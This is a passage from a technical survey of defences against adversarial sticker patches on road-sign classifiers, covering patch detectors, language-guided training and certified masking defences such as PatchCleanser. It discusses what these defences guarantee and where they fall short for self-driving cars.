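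Zheng and colleagues attribute natural-looking patches' ability to evade defences to training on too narrow a range of patches. Earlier researchers thought these patches evaded defences because they had less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference. Retraining three defences on the new collection of 94,000 pictures raised their scores by 15 points on average, including on some types of patch that weren't in the training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) likewise names the lack of patch datasets as a major obstacle to better defences.

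Many detectors also assume that there is only one patch, although the best-known stop-sign attack used several stickers. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) addresses this. Its detector marks every position in the output of the network's first layer where the value is above a threshold. It repeats this with 20 thresholds, each time measuring how many positions it has marked and how they cluster. A small second network uses these measurements to decide whether the picture contains a patch. Because the detector uses many thresholds, an attacker can't evade it by staying just below a single fixed one.

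On ImageNet pictures with one patch, SpaNN was right 96.7% of the time and an older detector, Themis, 97.7%. With four patches, SpaNN reached 97.3% and Themis only 57.8%, not much better than guessing. (These figures cover clean pictures and successful attacks.)

Byrd Victorica and colleagues then computed patches designed both to hide people from a detector and to evade SpaNN. As the researchers gave more weight to evasion, the patches lost their effect on the detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to find them. The same patches also evaded Jedi and Themis far more often than those methods' developers had reported for adaptive attacks. This seems to contradict the favourable result for Jedi above, but both methods raise an alarm only if covering the suspicious area changes the detector's output, so they may have missed some patches because those patches no longer affected the detector.

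*PatchBlock* (2026) presents a defence light enough for small on-board computers and reports a best-case accuracy recovery of 77%. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that earlier defences dealt only with patches, not with patterns that cover a whole object. A poster over an entire stop sign is closer to such a pattern, and masking it would leave no clean part of the sign to classify.

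The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues and by Byrd Victorica and colleagues used people and everyday objects, not road signs. A road sign is a flat printed shape that stands out from its surroundings, so a patch finder might well mask the sign itself. Even after detecting a patch, the car still has to work out what the sign means. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that even a perfect detector leaves open what to do with the altered picture.

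### Training with descriptions of signs

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) try to make a sign classifier more robust without training it on any attacks. Their method, LAMDA, uses language during training. A vision-language model describes each type of sign, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder then turns the descriptions and sign names into lists of numbers, which stay fixed.

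The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{description}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}$$

The first part is the usual loss for the correct label. The second is low when the network's internal values for a picture, after a small conversion step, lie close to the description of the right sign and far from the descriptions of other signs. The third replaces the usual all-or-nothing target with graded ones, so that signs with similar names get similar targets. Both weights were 1 in the main tests. After training, the researchers discard the text and the conversion step, leaving an ordinary classifier that runs as fast as before.

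They tested four networks on the German dataset GTSRB and the US dataset LISA, against shadows, projected light and RP2 patches. They computed every attack on a different network from the one being tested, so these were transfer attacks. For comparison, they tried nine simple defences, each with its best settings. The table shows accuracy on GTSRB signs with RP2 patches, and by how many percentage points LAMDA and three of the simple defences each changed it.

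| Network | No defence | LAMDA | JPEG compression | Fewer colour levels | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.4% | +4.4 | +8.7 | −4.7 | −5.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 55.3% | +5.1 | +4.6 | −2.7 | −9.4 |
| Swin-T | 66.9% | +2.2 | −9.0 | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.9% | +1.9 | −0.8 | +9.0 | +7.4 |

A simple defence beat LAMDA on three of the four networks, but it wasn't the same defence each time. LAMDA improved results for every combination of network, dataset and attack, while each of the nine simple defences made at least one combination worse. On LISA, LAMDA added 2.1 to 7.9 points against RP2. Its largest gain on GTSRB was 12.5 points, against shadows.

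LAMDA's gains against patches are small, and some of them may come from classifying signs better in general. On ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on clean GTSRB pictures, almost as much as the 4.4 points on pictures with patches. Adding the reported gains to the starting figures gives a surprisingly high clean accuracy of 99.99% for all four networks, above the 99.46% of the winning entry in the 2011 contest. Other researchers should check this result before relying on much smaller differences.

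One control experiment does suggest that the language matters. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the descriptions and names with irrelevant text, ResNet-18 did worse than with ordinary training, on both clean pictures and signs with shadows.

They also stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances. They tested four networks on each photograph. The networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 tests after ordinary training and in 12 with LAMDA. But there were only four photographs of one sign, and the longest distance was 4.6 metres, about a third of what a car needs to stop at 30 mph.

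MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave testing attacks designed against the defended network itself to future work. The tests would be easy to run because a network trained with LAMDA is an ordinary classifier, with no preprocessing step that obscures its gradients.

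## Defences with a mathematical guarantee against patches

Every defence in the previous section might still fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof, like the ones described earlier for scattered pixels. For patches, the proof shows that no patch up to a stated size can make the defended classifier mislabel a particular image, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed.

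Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be all the pictures an attacker can make from the clean picture $x$ by adding one permitted patch. The defended classifier $D$ has a certificate for $x$, with correct label $y$, if

$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)$$

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that have such a certificate, and no permitted patch can push accuracy below it. The proof starts from a clean picture and its correct label, so researchers can run it on a test set, but a car can't run it on a sign that may already have a sticker on it. (By its title, *MRCert* (2026) works on certifying pictures after deployment that already contain a patch.)

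### Bounding every layer

Chiang and colleagues, who broke two uncertified defences, also published the first certified defence against patches. For a patch at a known position, each colour value inside the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and each value outside it is fixed. The method carries these ranges through the network, much as box verifiers do for changes to a few pixels. If a unit multiplies a patch pixel's value by 2 and subtracts a fixed pixel value of 0.3, the result must lie between −0.3 and 1.7. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, no patch at that position can change the label. The program repeats this check for every possible position. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture.

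Such ranges are often too wide to prove anything, so Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. This made the networks much less accurate. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5 by 5 patches and labelled only 47.8% of clean pictures correctly. Training that network on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so they used a few positions at a time. They thought the method was unlikely to work on ImageNet.

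### Letting each vote see only part of the picture

A patch is a single block, so its pixels can't be scattered across the picture. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* to improve on their earlier certificate for scattered pixels. Their classifier processes one narrow column of the picture at a time, with everything else hidden, and votes for a label. On CIFAR-10, the columns are 4 pixels wide and start at each of the 32 horizontal positions, wrapping round at the edge, which gives 32 rounds of voting.

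A patch $m$ pixels wide touches $m+s-1$ columns of width $s$. For a 5-pixel patch, that is 8 columns. In the worst case, all 8 had voted for the leading label and the attacker moves every one of those votes to the same rival, so the lead shrinks by 16. The leading label is therefore safe if

$$n_{\text{top}}-n_{\text{rival}}>2(m+s-1)$$

for every rival. Suppose "dog" has 23 votes and "cat" has 6. After the worst possible attack, "dog" still wins by 15 to 14. If "dog" starts with 22, the result is a tie at 14, and a fixed rule for ties decides whether the picture gets a certificate. With 21, "dog" could lose by 13 to 14. (The votes needn't add up to 32, because a column with too little information can abstain, and one with strong evidence for several labels can vote for each.)

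The column method uses all 32 columns instead of a random sample, so its certificates can't be wrong by chance, as the earlier ones could. On CIFAR-10, it reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5 by 5 patches and an accuracy of 83.8% on clean pictures. On ImageNet, where a column shows too little of most objects, certified accuracy was 13.9% against a patch covering 2% of the picture, and accuracy on clean pictures was 44.6%.

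*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea inside the network. Each value in the last feature map of a ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole picture, so a small patch can affect most of these values. PatchGuard uses a network in which each value depends on only 17 by 17 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only a small window of values. But ordinary networks add up the evidence from all positions, so one very large value could still determine the label. PatchGuard therefore finds the window with the most evidence for each label and discards it before adding up the rest.

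Suppose the evidence for the wrong label "cat" outside the patch's window comes to 10. If the attacker adds 1,000 inside the window, the program discards that window and 10 remains. If the attacker adds only 4, another window with 5 may have the most evidence. The program then discards that one instead, and "cat" ends up with 10 − 5 + 4 = 9. Whatever the attacker does, "cat" can't get more than 10. The correct label can lose evidence both to the patch and to the program's discarding. If it still has more than every rival's maximum after both losses, wherever the patch is, the picture gets a certificate.

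PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the picture, and its accuracy on clean pictures was only 54.6%, because small regions of a picture provide weak evidence of what it shows. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantee brittle because it no longer holds if the patch is even slightly larger than the defender assumed.

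### PatchCleanser

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoided the loss of accuracy by using any ordinary classifier and hiding parts of the picture before it reaches the network. Nobody knows where the patch is, so the program tries many places:

1. It prepares a set of square masks such that any permitted patch lies completely under at least one of them.
2. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the masked picture. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
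3. If they don't, it finds the most common label. For every mask that gave a different label, it keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set as a second one, and classifies the results. If they all get the same label, it returns that label.
4. If no dissenting label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Masks that start every $s$ pixels must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide to ensure that one of them completely covers a patch of width $p$, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, with six masks in each direction, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the picture.

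A patch on a stop sign might make the classifier output "speed limit". In one possible case, 34 masks leave that label unchanged, one changes it to "yield", and one covers the patch and changes it to "stop". The program tests "yield" by adding second masks to the image that produced it. One of these covers the patch and changes the label to "stop", so the labels disagree and the program rejects "yield". When the program tests "stop", the first mask already hides the patch, so all the labels agree and the program returns "stop".

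To issue a certificate, the researchers check that the classifier labels the *clean* picture correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 such pictures. If all 666 are right, no permitted patch can succeed. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with M in place. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

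- In step 2, the labels can't all be wrong, because M gives the correct one.
- In step 3, a wrong dissenting label always fails, because M is one of the second masks. Adding it produces one of the 666 pictures, which gets the correct label and breaks the agreement.
- In step 4, the most common label can't be wrong. If it were, M would have been a dissenter in step 3, all its two-mask pictures would have had the correct label, and the program would already have returned it.

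Passing the check guarantees that a picture is safe, but some pictures that fail it may be safe too. The results on ImageNet with a vision transformer as the classifier were as follows.

| Patch, share of picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | over 80% | 20.5% |

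The same transformer without a defence scored 84.8% on clean pictures, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about one point. Xiang and colleagues also computed patches against the undefended transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then ran PatchCleanser on the attacked pictures. It labelled 77.2% of them correctly after a simple attack and 69.9% after a stronger one. The certified accuracy was 63.6%, and no patch of that size can reduce accuracy below that figure, even one designed to beat PatchCleanser.

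PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. It took 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. The undefended transformer took 17 milliseconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut PatchCleanser's time to 79 milliseconds but reduced certified accuracy to 44.3%. A patch that causes many disagreements between labels would slow the program further, since each dissenting label requires a second round. Xiang and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this by testing two masks that give different labels against each other. It has the same certified accuracy but makes slightly more mistakes on clean pictures.

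### Faster versions

PatchCleanser runs the whole network on every masked picture. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two. The first part, in which each value depends on only a small region of the picture, runs once. The program then applies each mask to the first part's output and repeats only the second part. A later split makes the defence faster but leaves less of the network able to combine information from the whole picture.

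They compared the main methods on ImageNet with a 2% patch. "Smoothed ViT" is the column method with a vision transformer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Column method | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
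| PatchCURE, latest split | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, middle split | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |

PatchCURE can give a guarantee with almost no loss of speed, but that guarantee then covers far fewer pictures than PatchCleanser's does. The fastest version of PatchCURE is also the most sensitive to larger patches.

In *CertMask* (2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues use only one round of masks, placed so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch. If the labels differ and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, but the rule, as described, seems to have a gap. Suppose there are 36 masks and $k$ is 4. If one masked picture is labelled correctly besides the four in which the mask covers the patch, there are 5 correct labels and 31 wrong ones. No label appears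 exactly four times, so the program returns the most common label, which is wrong. Unless the certificate excludes such patches, the reported gain isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's guarantee. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels, treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

### Raising an alarm instead

Certified *detection* gives a weaker guarantee. A patch may still make the classifier wrong, but never without setting off an alarm. Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, looks for disagreement between the classifier's predictions for masked copies of a picture. When Xiang and colleagues gave it the same masks as PatchCleanser, its certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74.3% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, but this setting raised more false alarms. When the two defences had similar accuracy on clean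 pictures, about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%.

Earlier methods of this kind can't certify a picture if the classifier mislabels it or gives its masked copies different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to many such pictures.

An attacker can still set off the alarm on purpose, and the car then has no reading of the sign. A human driver could take over, but a robotaxi would need a map or another source of information.

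### Certificates on road signs

Masking works on ImageNet because a dog, for example, is usually still recognisable with its head hidden, but many road signs differ only in a small symbol in the middle, which a mask can hide. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on 2,000 test images from the German dataset GTSRB, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary classifiers, it certified almost none of the images.

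Researchers traced the failure to the masks. On a small convolutional network, a single mask near the border led to an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden. The PatchCleanser tests on photographs of house numbers had a similar problem. In those tests, a ResNet's certified accuracy was 0.9% after ordinary training and 65.3% after training on pictures with random squares hidden.

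Saxena and colleagues likewise retrained their networks on signs hidden by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. They didn't change the defence itself, so the proof still applies.

| Network and training | Clean signs, no defence | Clean signs, defended | Certified | Attacked signs, no defence | Attacked signs, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
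| Small network, with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the classifiers slightly worse even on attacked signs. With the new training, it improved accuracy on attacked signs, but the attack was not adapted to the defence and tried only one random position per picture. The ResNet's accuracy against the best possible patch therefore lies between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%. Its error rate on clean signs is 6.3%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet without a defence.

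Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and don't report how many speed-limit signs received a certificate. Speed-limit signs are the hardest case, because a certificate requires the classifier to read the sign even when two masks hide most of the digits. McAfee's strip of tape would probably be small enough to count as a permitted patch, but the guarantee doesn't cover a sign without a certificate. A stop sign should be easier, because its shape and colour remain visible when the word is hidden.

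### Stickers on a real stop sign

If the picture is cropped exactly to a 30-inch stop sign, the patch allowed in these tests is a square 4.7 inches wide. Most attacks on real signs altered a larger area. The 2017 stickers were separate rectangles above and below the word "STOP", so a single mask covering them all would hide most of the sign.

PatchCleanser can handle several patches by using several masks at once. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches each covering 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. The number of masked copies to classify rises steeply with the number of patches. With 36 masks, the first round alone uses 666 copies of each picture for two patches and 7,806 for three. Certifying a picture against two patches requires the classifier to label it correctly under every combination of up to four masks, or about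 67,000 copies.

The shape of the patch also matters, because a long strip of tape may cover less than 1% of the picture but stick out from under a square mask. When Xiang and colleagues added masks for every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

If a sticker is larger than the defender assumed, the masks may be too small to cover it, and the proof no longer applies. The stickers by Zhao and colleagues covered 20% to 25% of the sign, and even on ImageNet only about a fifth of pictures had a certificate against a patch of that size. Defenders need to allow some margin in the assumed size, because a camera blurs the edges of a sticker into the pixels around it. On ImageNet, assuming a patch four times as large as the real one hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures but lowered certified accuracy. On road signs, a margin would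 probably reduce accuracy more, because the larger masks would hide more of the symbol.

The proof also assumes that everything outside the patch is unchanged. Shadows, projected light and faint changes to the whole picture break this assumption, which may be why an infrared laser defeated a certified defence in the tests described earlier.

Distant signs pose a different problem, because a 64-pixel mask can hide one completely in a 224-pixel picture of a whole street. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally lower for small objects. Cropping the picture around the sign avoids this, but the detector has to find the sign first, and a certificate for the classifier doesn't cover that step. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, offers a provable defence for detectors against hiding attacks, but it would not stop an appearing attack.

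All these certificates apply to single pictures, but a car's camera records video. Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some of the frames. Each frame takes 672 milliseconds, so a car travelling at 30 mph would get about five readings in the last 50 metres before a sign. If one frame has no certificate, the next may well have none either, so the five readings aren't independent chances. A car that stores the signs it detects might need only one correct reading of the stop sign, but it could also store a wrong label from a frame that the guarantee doesn't cover.
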